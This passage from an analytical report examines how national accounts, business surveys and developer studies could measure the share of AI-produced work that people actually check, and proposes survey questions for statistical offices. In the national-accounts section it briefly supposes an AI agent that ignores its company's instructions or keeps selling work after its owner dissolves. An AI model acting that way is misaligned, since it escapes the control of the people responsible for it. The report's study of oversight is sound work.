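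That connection matters because s_v depends on how much the two sets of tasks overlap. If m_A is 0.6 and m_H is 0.5, the overlap could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. It would be 0.3, as in Economy 1, if the two costs were unrelated. If the tasks that are easy to automate are mostly the ones that are easy to check, s_v would be close to 0.5 and only about a sixth of automated work would be too expensive to check. If they are mostly different tasks, as much as five sixths could be too expensive to check. Separate estimates of m_A and m_H don't show how much the tasks overlap, so researchers need to measure both costs for the same tasks.

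*The Backstory Behind "The Distillation of Work"*, by the software and consulting company Seampoint, describes a similar effort. The company scored nearly 19,000 tasks, covering 148 million US workers, on four constraints, including the cost of verification. Of the tasks it classed as ready for AI, 90% had trivial verification costs. Of those most resistant to AI, 73% would cost about as much to check as to do, or more. These figures support the model less strongly than they appear to, because they partly result from the scoring method. A task's highest score on the four constraints decides its class, so a task that is expensive to check can't count as ready for AI.

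Seampoint and Catalini and colleagues also disagree about what firms do when checking costs as much as AI saves. Seampoint argues that the economic case for AI then collapses, while in the model of Catalini and colleagues, firms deploy AI without checking it. A hospital that is liable for a wrong diagnosis may well decide against using AI, while a website that publishes thousands of product descriptions may use it unchecked. We can't tell from task scores which behaviour is more common, because they describe the work and not what firms do with it.

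*Execution and Evaluation* looks for effects in employment data. It scores 19,265 O*NET task statements by how far each consists of execution and, separately, for AI capability. Occupations heavy in execution shrank faster between 2022 and 2025 in sectors where more firms had been using AI in 2017. But the pattern disappeared when the study weighted AI adoption by employment, and the study couldn't separate AI use from software use in general. It concludes that the evidence for an effect of AI adoption is weak. Even a clear effect would have shown only that demand was moving from doing work towards judging it. Measuring how much AI work people check would still require data on the checks.

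## What national accounts show and miss

National accounts, the statistics governments use to calculate gross domestic product (GDP), cover nearly all paid production. They therefore already include the AI-driven output that firms sell and the wages that firms pay their reviewers, but under headings that predate AI. According to New Space Economy's *Measuring AI in the U.S. Economy* (2026), AI software falls under software, AI chips under semiconductors, and AI research under research and development. GDP has no separate line for AI or for the work of checking its output.

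To calculate GDP, statisticians start with each producer's output, which is mostly what it sells. They subtract intermediate consumption, meaning the goods and services the producer bought and used up, such as electricity or a month's software subscription. The remainder is value added. The value added of all producers, adjusted for taxes and subsidies on products, sums to GDP. Most value added goes to employees as wages or to owners as profit. The supply and use tables, a more detailed part of the accounts, list the products each industry makes and buys.

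### When a firm stops checking

Suppose a firm sells AI-written market reports for $1,000,000 a year. It buys $200,000 of inputs, including $80,000 of AI services. It pays its reviewers $200,000 and its other staff $300,000. Its value added is $1,000,000 − $200,000 = $800,000, of which $500,000 is wages and $300,000 is profit. These figures are the same whether the reviewers read every report or none.

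If the firm dismisses the reviewers and the price of the reports stays the same, value added is still $800,000. Wages fall by $200,000 and profit rises by the same amount. The table also covers two other choices, paying an outside company $200,000 to review the reports or paying $50,000 for an AI system to check them.

| | Sales | Inputs | Value added | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read every report | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
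| Reviewers read nothing | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| No reviewers | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Outside reviewers | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| AI checker | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | $750,000 | $300,000 | $450,000 |

If the firm uses outside reviewers instead of its own employees, its value added falls by $200,000, but the reviewing company and its suppliers gain that amount, so GDP doesn't change. Because the outside review is bought and sold, a statistician could in principle find it in the supply and use tables, which don't show checks by the firm's own employees.

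A fall in the share of income that goes to wages doesn't show that less work is being checked either. If the firm had kept its reviewers and dismissed analysts who earned $200,000 in total, its accounts would match the row for a firm with no reviewers.

Productivity statistics can make the loss of checking look like progress. Suppose the reviewers worked 4,000 hours a year and the other staff 6,000, and value added was $80 per hour. Without the reviewers, the same total value added works out to $133 per hour, a rise of two thirds. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025), a paper on the problems AI creates for economic statistics, points out that national accounts should treat a change in quality as a change in the volume of output. If unchecked reports are 10% worse, real output should therefore fall by 10%, even if the price stays the same. To make that correction, statisticians would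 need to know how many more errors the reports contain, which isn't recorded in the invoice or the payroll.

Government services can move in the opposite direction. Coyle and Poquiz note that statisticians often value public services at the cost of providing them, because nobody pays a market price. If a benefits office costs $1,000,000 a year to run and lays off reviewers who cost $200,000 a year, its measured output falls to $800,000, even if those reviewers had been approving every case unread.

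A missed error can affect the accounts later, but in a misleading way. If a household pays a specialist $500 to repair the damage from bad AI advice, the repair counts as consumption and adds to GDP. If a business pays instead, the specialist's value added rises and the business's falls, so total value added may not change.

### Whose control counts

The rules for national accounts come from the System of National Accounts (SNA), an international manual. The UN Economic and Social Council adopted the latest version in June 2025 through its resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). The United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* keeps the basic framework of the 2008 edition and adds guidance on subjects such as digitalisation, according to its publication page.

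The definition of production can seem to require human oversight. A late draft of the relevant chapter, in the UK Statistics Authority's *SNA Chapters* (2024), defines production as turning labour, capital, goods and services into other goods or services "under the control and responsibility of an institutional unit". An institutional unit is a body that can own assets and make contracts, such as a company, government agency or household. It must own the resulting goods or have a right to payment for the services. The draft also says that a natural process "without any human involvement or direction" is not production, so fish farming counts but wild fish multiplying in international waters do not.

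This requirement is much weaker than meaningful human verification. Fish farming counts as production even if nobody inspects the fish, and an automated report service counts even if nobody reads the reports. The unit in control is the company, and nobody inside it has to understand the work. The United Nations' *Report of the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts* (2023) similarly uses "control" of a corporation to mean the ability to determine its general policy. The usual test for private owners is holding more than half of the voting power, which a shareholder can do without seeing any of the company's output.

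The definition presumes that somebody is responsible. Suppose an AI agent kept selling analyses after the company that ran it had dissolved, and held the payments in an account that no person or company could reach. The process wouldn't be natural, but no institutional unit would control it or own the proceeds. Statisticians would have to find an owner for the agent or leave its output out of GDP. If the agent belonged to a functioning company but ignored its instructions, its sales would enter GDP as usual, because the company would remain responsible.

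### AI as software

The new SNA treats AI systems as a special type of software. The United Nations' *Chapter 22*, a draft of the SNA's digitalisation chapter, calls the category "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems" and encourages countries to report AI separately within it. Data that can train more than one system are a separate asset. If an AI system improves through use, the draft doesn't count the improvement as new investment, although statisticians may assume the system will last longer.

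AI appears under this heading only when a firm owns it or holds a long licence. When a firm pays for AI by the month, statisticians count it as a service and subtract it as an input. Suppose the report firm replaces its $80,000 annual subscription with a two-year licence costing $160,000. The licence counts as an investment, so the firm's inputs fall to $120,000 a year and its value added rises to $880,000. Subtracting $80,000 a year for the licence's depreciation brings value added back to $800,000. A change in the contract can therefore raise gross value added, the version that enters GDP, by 10%, but dismissing every reviewer would not change it.

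Countries also adopt new versions of the SNA slowly. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) still calculates GDP under the 2008 version, which doesn't mention AI explicitly, according to its *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026. Once the new category is in use, it will show how much firms invest in AI systems, but the output of those systems will still be counted within reports, legal services, software and everything else firms sell.

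### Why input-output tables miss changes in process

Coyle and Poquiz argue that AI will change how firms work at least as much as it changes what they buy and sell. They compare AI to the steam engine. If input-output tables, which trace what industries buy from one another, had existed during the Industrial Revolution, they would have shown more steam engines going into production and more cotton coming out, but not that the work had moved from homes into factories. To see that, someone would have had to count factories and urban textile workers.

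In one example, a newsroom uses AI to draft routine articles, and a smaller staff of editors selects, corrects and fact-checks them. Official statistics record fewer people under the occupation "Journalists and Newspaper Editors", but they miss the change in the job from writing to judging because the title stays the same.

Suppose a newsroom has 20 reporters and 5 editors and publishes 100 articles a day. It adopts AI, dismisses 15 reporters and raises its daily output to 400. Because reporters and editors share an occupation code, the statistics show only a fall from 25 journalists to 10. If each editor spends seven hours a day reading articles, the time available for each article has fallen from 21 minutes to just over 5. A reader would want to know this, but calculating it requires the number of articles and the hours that editors spend reading them.

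Coyle and Poquiz want statistics on tasks as well as on jobs and products. They propose asking people in labour force surveys which tasks they do, how long they spend on them and which technologies they use. They also suggest collecting data on workers' time use and auditing workflows within firms. A workflow audit would reveal the most about checking, because auditors could trace an article from the AI's draft to publication and record who opened it. It would also be the hardest to carry out across an economy. Existing time-use surveys are cheaper to use, but Coyle and Poquiz describe them as often infrequent, coarse and disconnected from production statistics.

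They also want statistical agencies to find out which AI services firms buy. Current surveys tend to combine these with other software services, and firms get some AI as part of products such as Microsoft 365. Official surveys of AI use usually ask whether a firm uses AI, but not how much it spends or on what. Better purchase data would show where AI-driven output is likely to be, and so where to look for human checks.

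### Estimates of the size of the AI economy

Several economists and statistical agencies are trying to make AI visible in the national accounts. In *Measuring the AI economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate US production of AI by combining the computing that runs AI models for users with the computing that trains and develops new ones. They then adjust for quality, using the falling price of a fixed level of performance and how fast algorithms are improving.

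They estimate that in 2024 and 2025 spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year, computing capacity by over 200%, and quality-adjusted AI output by over 2,000%. Spending thus multiplied by about 2.4 each year and output by about 21, which implies that the price of a given quality of AI work fell by nearly 90% a year. A companion brief, Korinek and McKelvey's *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, puts "AI GDP", the value added of the AI sector, at about $250 billion in 2025 and estimates that it grew by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality.

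Quality-adjusted output can grow without giving people more to check, so these figures don't show that people now have over 20 times as much AI work to review. Suppose the computing that used to produce one passable report now produces one excellent report. Quality-adjusted output has risen, but a reviewer still has one report to read, and it may contain fewer errors. If the same improvement had gone into producing 20 passable reports, the reviewer would have 20 times as much to read, though the growth rate could be the same.

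AI GDP also measures what the AI sector produces, while the verified share concerns what everyone produces with AI. The report firm contributes at most $80,000 to the AI sector's sales, but its AI-driven output is worth $1,000,000. This ratio varies widely among firms, so multiplying AI GDP by an average ratio wouldn't give a reliable total for AI-driven output. Korinek and McKelvey intend their measures to complement the national accounts and perhaps become building blocks for new ones, which is a reasonable use for them.

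The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates American GDP, is also concentrating on production. Arora (2026), the bureau's director, announced in June that it would release experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy later that year. He said they would cover AI production through activities such as data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. The ONS is planning an account of AI's contribution to the British economy and has identified the relevant product categories. These projects should improve estimates of firms' purchases of AI, but the activities Arora lists do not include checking.

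### Productivity gains and missing reviewers

BEA economists Highfill and Samuels (2026) also looked for effects of AI on the industries that use it. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, they studied 61 private industries from 1998 to 2023. They classed an industry as AI-intensive if it belonged to one of the sectors with the highest shares of businesses using AI in 2022. They then tested whether these industries departed from their earlier trends in 2022 and 2023 more than other industries did.

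One outcome was growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour, capital and purchased inputs doesn't explain. In the AI-intensive industries, it was about 2 percentage points a year higher than their earlier trend and the experience of other industries would predict. Labour and purchased services contributed less to these industries' growth. The economists present this as evidence that AI raises productivity and saves on inputs, but stress that it is preliminary.

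A firm that dismisses its reviewers would produce the same pattern, because its measured output stays the same while its labour falls, which raises measured productivity. A firm that stops paying outside testers would also use fewer purchased services. The higher productivity may instead come from AI helping people work faster. The industry accounts can't separate the two explanations, because both have the same effect on measured output and inputs.

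The productivity result is also fragile. It comes from two years of data on 11 AI-intensive industries, before firms used anything like today's agents. When Highfill and Samuels instead classified industries by their use of AI in 2018, the productivity effect was no longer statistically significant, although they still found labour savings. Using more recent data, US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on economy-wide productivity appears small so far. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity mainly to developments that began before generative AI spread.

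An April 2026 paper by Highfill and Samuels applies a similar method to prices. According to New Space Economy's summary, prices grew more slowly in AI-intensive industries, and a lower contribution from labour accounted for about half of the difference. Slower price growth could mean that the same products became cheaper or that their quality fell. If the report firm dismisses its reviewers and passes the whole $200,000 saving on to its customers, its prices fall by 20%. A price index would record a cheaper report if it treated checked and unchecked reports as the same product, but would count part of the price cut as a cut in quality if it treated them as different products.

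BEA's July paper is less relevant to the question. According to TechInformed, the paper compares businesses' expected AI use with their actual use six months later, and finds that early adopters' reasons for using AI didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries.

Highfill and Samuels end the February paper by recommending more industry detail, questions that stay the same from year to year, and a way to reduce the number of businesses that answer "don't know" when asked about AI. They also want definitions that separate producing AI from using it. These changes would help statisticians estimate AI-driven output by industry, but measuring how much of that output people check would require an additional question about what they do with it.

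### What a satellite account for verification would need

National accountants use satellite accounts for activities that the main accounts don't separate out. BEA has compiled them for outdoor recreation, tourism, the marine economy and the digital economy. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) describes how statisticians build these accounts. They identify the relevant products in the supply and use tables, estimate what share of each product belongs in the account, and then calculate output, value added, employment and pay by industry.

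A satellite account for verification could follow the same steps for checks that firms buy, such as software testing and audits. But the tables divide some products more finely than others. Highfill and colleagues note that the tables list three types of powered circular-saw blade for woodworking but have a single category for engineering services. An audit of an AI system's loan decisions could easily share a category with work that has nothing to do with AI. Statisticians would need data from outside the tables to estimate how much of the category concerns AI-driven output.

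Checks by a firm's own staff aren't a product, so the supply and use tables have no entry for them. The account would need data on the hours people spend checking AI-driven output, which could come from time-use and labour force surveys. Job titles could be a rough substitute. Highfill and colleagues suggest using employment in occupations such as "software quality assurance analysts and testers" to track trends in AI software production. But many of these people test code that humans wrote, and programmers, lawyers and editors do much of the checking of AI work, though their job titles don't mention it.

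The account would also need each industry's purchases of AI services, to show whether checking keeps up with AI use. Suppose workers in an industry spend 1.2 million hours a year checking AI-driven output, at $50 an hour, and the industry spends another $20 million a year on outside testing. Checking then costs $80 million a year. If the industry buys $40 million of AI services that year, it spends $2 on checking for every $1 of AI services.

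The following year, the industry spends the same amounts, but the price of AI services has halved. The ratio is still 2 to 1, although the industry now gets twice as much AI work and each piece receives half as much checking. A satellite account would therefore need a price index for AI services. Highfill and colleagues expect that estimates of AI prices will have to rely on private data until governments collect their own. Even with a good index, an increase in AI services may mean better documents instead of more of them, as in the estimates by Korinek and McKelvey.

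Spending on checks also does not measure the detection rate. An hour of clicking "approve" costs as much as an hour of careful reading by the same person. If reviewers got better tools and found the same errors in half the time, the account would show checking falling by half.

### Hours set a ceiling

Hours are still useful, because they limit how much people could have read. Suppose a company has 1,000 reviewers who each spend 1,500 hours a year reading code, at no more than 400 lines an hour. Together they can read at most 1,000 × 1,500 × 400 = 600 million lines. If the company's AI systems write 3 billion lines that year, the reviewers could have read at most 20% of them.

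The actual figure is probably lower. If reviewers spend half their time on code that people wrote, the ceiling on review coverage falls from 20% to 10%. It falls further if two people read the same lines or if anyone rereads a passage. If reviewers catch half of all serious errors, a 20% ceiling on review coverage means a 10% ceiling on the verified share.

A ceiling can disprove a company's claim. If this company claimed that people had reviewed 90% of its AI-written code, its reviewers would have had to read 2.7 billion lines in 1.5 million hours, which is 1,800 lines an hour, or one every two seconds. A claim of 15% could be true, but the hours wouldn't confirm it, since the reviewers might have used the time poorly.

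A company could dispute two inputs to this calculation, the reading speed and the number of hours spent reading. At 800 lines an hour the ceiling would be 40%, so the speed used should be one that even a fast reader could not exceed while still following the code. The hours must include everyone who reads the code. If 500 programmers outside the review team each spend 300 hours a year reading AI-written code, they add 60 million lines and raise the ceiling to 22%. A survey that missed these programmers would set the ceiling too low.

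The 20% is also a share of lines of code. Reviewers who concentrate on the most valuable or dangerous code could cover much more than 20% of the total value or risk.

### The comparison with household production

Unpaid household work suggests how hard such an account would be to produce. The 2024 SNA draft leaves most of it out of GDP, including cooking, cleaning and childcare that people do for their own household. Its stated reasons are that this work has little effect on the rest of the economy, that it usually has no market price, and that including it would make the accounts less useful for policy. But the draft encourages countries to measure this work in extended accounts. Statisticians commonly value the hours at what it would cost to hire someone to do the same work. Coyle and Poquiz point out that this method implicitly treats human effort as the main source of household output,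 which will be less true as machines do more of the housework.

An account of paid checking would be easier in one respect, because reviewers' wages are already in GDP. Statisticians would need to separate them from other wages but wouldn't have to invent a price. Checks by customers are more like housework. If a customer spends 20 minutes checking an answer from a bank's chatbot, nobody pays for that time and GDP doesn't include it. A bank that dismissed its reviewers could shift much of the checking to its customers, and an account that counted only paid hours would record only the drop in paid checking.

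Hours spent checking AI-driven output would probably be harder to collect than hours spent on housework. People generally know whether they cooked dinner, but an employee who rewrites part of a document may not know whether AI wrote it, or whether to describe the work as checking or writing. Estimates for each industry would also require a large and expensive sample. A survey of 10,000 workers, spread evenly over the 61 industries in Highfill and Samuels' data, would reach about 164 in each. If one in ten had checked AI-driven output on the day surveyed, each industry's estimate would be based on about 16 people.

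Publication delays would do more damage than they do in household statistics, because AI use changes faster than the time people spend cooking. Suppose the 3 billion lines in the code example triple every year, while the number of reviewers and their reading speed stay the same. An account published two years late would report a ceiling of 20%, but AI systems would by then be writing 27 billion lines a year, and the true ceiling would be about 2%.

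Two years may be optimistic. The February 2026 BEA paper used industry data that ended in 2023. Highfill and colleagues say that changing government data collections to isolate AI production "would take many years", and checking fits existing categories even less well than AI production does. In the earlier case of computing, Highfill and Samuels recall, about 13 years passed between economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark about the missing productivity gains from computers and a consensus on how much information technology had contributed to growth. Meanwhile, statisticians had to change the accounts, and BEA began to count software purchases as investment only in 1999.

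Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes a quicker index of AI use that would combine surveys with usage data from AI providers. It also proposes longer-term accounts that would separately identify AI capital, AI services, shifts in labour and household time use. Usage data could reduce the delay in estimating how much AI systems produce, but wouldn't show how much of that output people read afterwards. For example, a provider usually can't see whether a lawyer examined a contract its model wrote.

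Political support for better AI statistics has mostly concerned jobs. The Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) describes a widespread consensus in favour of better measurement, and notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks the main statistical agencies to study AI's effects on the labour market. Questions about human checking could be added to the agencies' existing surveys, which would be much cheaper than building a new one. In 2019 the National Science Foundation added a question about AI to its survey of business research, and 2,590 companies reported spending on AI research and development. According to Highfill and colleagues, the survey hasn't asked about AI consistently since then, so the answers can't show a trend.

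## Surveys of workers and employers

The US Census Bureau could add a question about checking to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which it sends to a sample of about 1.2 million businesses. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Allen (2026), gives the wording of the survey's main AI question. The question covers the last two weeks and used to read, "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" In November 2025 the Bureau changed the ending to "in any of its business functions". A business can answer yes whether it used AI once to reword an email or has AI agents handle every order.

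The Bureau also ran a longer AI supplement that winter. Its request for approval, *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025), lists new questions on business functions, AI techniques and employees' use of generative AI, but none on checking AI output. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report the results in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. About 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10% of those asked. Of the firms using AI, 66% said it only augmented workers' tasks, meaning it helped with them but did not replace them. This does not show that workers oversee the AI, because an employee who sends out AI-written letters unread is also doing an augmented task.

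In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed moving three AI questions into the regular survey. According to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), the questions cover generative AI use, AI's effect on the number of employees, and its effect on new employees. The Bureau is still considering other AI topics for later editions.

The U.S. Census Bureau asks workers about AI in a separate household survey. *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) gives results from March. Workers said how many more hours they would have needed without AI, and 31% of those who had used it in the last week answered one to two hours. These answers don't show how much time workers spent checking, because an employee who saved three hours on drafting and spent two of them checking would report the same one hour saved as an employee who saved one hour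 and checked nothing.

A British government survey comes closer to measuring human verification. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology surveyed 3,500 businesses by telephone between February and May 2025 for its *AI Adoption Research*. *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026), Aktagon's summary of the findings, reports that 84% of AI users apply "at least some checking" to AI output. A firm that reads one AI-written reply in 500 would count, as would a firm that reads them all. The figure therefore implies that at most 16% of users check nothing, but it is of very little help in estimating how much AI output people review.

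### Counting firms, workers or output

Official adoption rates depend on the unit counted. Allen reports that about 18% of US firms used AI at the end of 2025, that 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and that 78% of the workforce was employed at firms that had adopted AI. These figures come from three different surveys, but the rate can also vary with the unit within a single survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts adoption at 18% when every firm counts equally and at 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The unweighted rate had reached 19.8% by 3 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

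Calculating the verified share requires a different denominator, the amount of AI-driven output, which none of these surveys measures. A company with ten employees and a thousand agents may produce more AI-driven output than a bank with 10,000 employees who occasionally use a chatbot.

Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, reports in *Autonomous operations hits an inflection point* that a human verifies 69% of decisions made by agentic AI, based on a survey of 919 leaders responsible for such systems. The figure appears to use the right unit, the individual decision, but the company doesn't give the wording of the question or explain how it combined the answers. Suppose people check 90 of 100 agent decisions at one firm and 10,000 of 100,000 at another. The average of the two firms' percentages is 50%, but people checked only about 10% of all the decisions. Leaders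 would also need good records to know the percentage for even their own firm.

### How long people spend checking

Several companies have asked workers how much time they spend dealing with AI's mistakes. The largest of these studies, Glean's *Work AI Index*, found that "digital workers" spend an average of 6.4 hours a week on what it calls botsitting. This includes checking output, but also supplying missing context, rerunning prompts and repairing bad answers, so the average doesn't show how much time workers spend on checking alone. Glean sells workplace AI, but Paul Leonardi, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, co-wrote the study, which surveyed 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, according to *The secret overhead of the AI boom*.

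A poll by the document software company Foxit measured validation separately and found that workers spent 3 hours and 50 minutes a week on it and executives 4 hours and 20 minutes, according to TechRadar's *How much time is AI really saving your workers*. Zapier, which sells automation software, found that users spent about 4.5 hours a week cleaning up AI-generated material, according to Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week*. The three totals can't be averaged because they cover different activities, but they suggest that many office workers who use AI spend hours a week dealing with its output. People may not remember those hours accurately. Leonardi told the Miami Herald that most people don't realise how much time they spend working on the tools.

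The US Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to add AI questions to the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for a full 24 hours, so official data on AI use should be available in a few years. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reports that the questions will run for two years from January 2027. They will cover whether people use AI, for which tasks, how use differs between groups, and how it relates to time spent on work, home, education and leisure. The listed topics do not include time spent checking AI's work. The Bureau took comments on the plan until 8 September 2026.

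### What software engineers report about review

Surveys about software development include the most direct questions about review. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote, but it doesn't give the exact wording of the questions.

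However, 82% of respondents in the same survey said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it enters the main codebase. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% work in organisations that do both.

The 82% is a share of respondents, so it doesn't measure review coverage. If "most" means more than half, coverage is between 50% and 100% in these respondents' organisations and between zero and 50% in the others, so the average across respondents could be anywhere from 41% to 91%. Weighting by the amount of code could change this average, since the organisations that produce the most code may be those whose reviewers can't keep up. Half of the respondents said each developer was submitting at least 25% more changes for review than before the organisation adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said the changes had grown larger.

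The survey also provides some evidence on the quality of review. Asked how well they understand the code, 58% said they grasp its intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests, for a total of 69%. Assuming again that the same people answered both questions, at least 51% of respondents reported both that people review most AI-generated code and that they do not fully understand it themselves. A reviewer who knows what a payment function is for may notice that it charges the wrong customer but miss that it rounds refunds incorrectly. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system.

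CodeRabbit benefits if readers conclude that human reviewers are overwhelmed, so an independent survey should repeat these questions. CodeRabbit does seem to follow its own advice, since its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review.

### A fall from 75% to 56% in one month

The technology news site VentureBeat surveys companies about whether AI agents may change live systems without human approval. Plumb (2026) reports the August results in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. Among organisations that use autonomous agents, 32% already allowed some changes based on automated tests alone, and 24% were building towards this within a year. The reported percentages combine these two groups.

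Chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall. August's survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with agents. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026) gives July's figure as 108. If both groups were random samples, the margin of error on the 19-point fall would be about 12 or 13 points.

The samples were not random, because a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members chose to take part each month. Plumb considers whether a change in job roles might explain the result. Final decision-makers on buying AI rose from 44% to 53% of respondents, which should have raised the share that allowed or planned unreviewed changes. In July that share was 88% among decision-makers, which implies about 65% among everyone else. With August's mix of roles and July's opinions, the overall share would have been about 77%.

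The two groups probably differed in other ways, because the share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month, and it is unlikely that so many companies adopted one supplier's product in four weeks. The share allowing or planning unreviewed changes also rose before it fell. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap*, on an earlier wave in June, put it at about two thirds.

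Some of the fall may still be real. Managers can abandon a plan in a month, and the share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. Putting human approval back into systems that already run without it would take longer. VentureBeat could largely settle this by surveying the same companies twice and reporting current practice separately from plans. Even then, the survey couldn't show what share of changes people approve, because a company would count towards the total if it let one low-risk agent update one internal page.

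### What developers mean by "review"

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 experienced developers what they do when they oversee software agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers let participants define oversight themselves, and some included work done before the agent starts, such as listing files it must never delete or agreeing a plan with it. Few watched agents as they worked. Participants discussed reviewing the finished code more than any other form of oversight.

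The developers reviewed AI-generated code in very different ways, though all of them could truthfully say in a survey that they review it. One said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another looked at the agent's plan and ignored most of what came after. Several relied on test results because these are quicker to read than code. Others skimmed the names of functions or the agent's summary of its changes. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed.

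Even reading every line of code may not be enough to verify it. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." The developer may have lacked the knowledge to recognise a serious error. A survey that measured only how much of the code people read would put this review in the same category as an expert's.

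The same person may also review differently from one task to the next. A developer who builds prototypes let the agent "run wild", while others checked an agent's changes to older, interconnected systems more strictly than they would check a colleague's. Dhanorkar and colleagues chose heavy users at well-resourced companies, who mostly gave agents small tasks, so the interviews can't show how common each habit is. They are more useful for writing the answer options for a larger survey, since a yes to "Do you review AI output?" would cover all of these habits.

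### Who answers, and what they want to say

People often give survey answers that make them look good. Allen suggests that this bias may have changed direction for AI use. Workers and firms once had reason to hide it because of security concerns, while senior leaders may now feel pressure to report it as a sign of efficiency. Employees mostly have reason to overstate how much they check AI work, because admitting that they forwarded it unread makes them look careless. Asking whether they checked their last piece of work, rather than whether they usually check, makes it harder for them to report a good intention instead of what they did.

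The person answering for a firm may also not know whether or how much it uses AI. In late 2025, 10% to 11% of BTOS respondents answered "do not know" to the question about AI use. ONS results for Britain, from June 2026, show that larger businesses are much more likely than smaller ones to be unsure how extensively they use AI. DSIT's interviewers asked for the person responsible for technology, but the department acknowledges that its survey can't detect AI that employees use without approval. Managers who don't know about that use can't report whether anyone checks the results.

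### Three questions a statistical office could ask

The first question, for workers, could be added to the Census Bureau's household survey or to the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving federal survey data collection on AI's workforce impacts* already proposes adding three monthly questions on AI adoption to the latter.

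> Think of the last piece of work an AI tool produced for you. Before anyone relied on it, which of these did you do? Nothing; skimmed it or read a summary; ran a test; read all of it; compared it with other information. About how many pieces of work did AI tools produce for you last week?

Asking workers what they did with the last document they received would separate reading from skimming and show which kinds of work people release unread. The survey would also need to ask how many documents each worker received, because the amounts differ. If one worker received a single document and read it, and another received 50 and did nothing with the last one, half of the workers checked their latest document. Weighted by volume, the estimate is that 1 in 51 documents was checked, or about 2%. The answers wouldn't show whether the readers would have noticed a serious error, and they would miss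 everything that agents do without sending the result to an employee.

The second question would suit the American Time Use Survey.

> How many minutes did you spend yesterday checking work that an AI system had produced? Count time spent reading it, testing it and comparing it with other information. Do not count time spent writing prompts or redoing the work yourself.

The answers would provide the data on hours that a satellite account for verification would need. They would exclude time spent writing prompts, which inflates the figure for botsitting. Combined with data on the volume of output, they would also give an upper limit on review coverage. They wouldn't show what people read or how well they read it.

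The third is for businesses. The BTOS could put it only to those that report using AI, so most firms would never see it.

> In the last two weeks, about how many refunds, loan or job applications, and changes to software in use did AI systems handle? For how many of these did a person examine the individual case before the result took effect? Did you take these numbers from records or estimate them?

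Adding up the numbers across firms, with the survey's usual weights, would give review coverage for each type of decision. A firm with 100,000 decisions would then count for more than a firm with 100. The figures would still include cases where a manager clicked without reading, if the firm counted those as examinations. They would also miss any type of decision left off the list, so the list should concentrate on cases where errors do the most harm. The last part would let statisticians publish figures based on records separately from guesses. They could then ask some of the firms with records to show them, and compare the firms' answers with what reviewers did.

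Before using any of these questions, a statistical office should test them in interviews, as the Census Bureau did in two rounds for its AI supplement. Interviewers could ask each person to describe the last check they made, then compare that description with the answer they chose. If people who had only looked at a plan kept choosing "read all of it", the office would need to rewrite the options.

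## What companies disclose and what the law requires them to report

AI developers publish more about their own use of AI than most of their customers do, and some of their figures come from usage records instead of surveys. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Google's figure, at least, has risen quickly. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues cited 50%, from Alphabet's results call for the last quarter of 2025.

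### What the developers' figures count

The share of code written by AI depends on when the company counts the lines. Suppose an AI tool writes 900 lines, and a programmer deletes 300 of them and adds 200. The finished code has 800 lines, of which the tool wrote 600, or 75%. If the company counts every line written, including those later deleted, the tool's share is 900 out of 1,100, or 82%. The 300 deleted lines are the clearest sign that somebody examined the work, and the first figure leaves them out. Neither figure shows whether anyone read the tool's remaining 600 lines.

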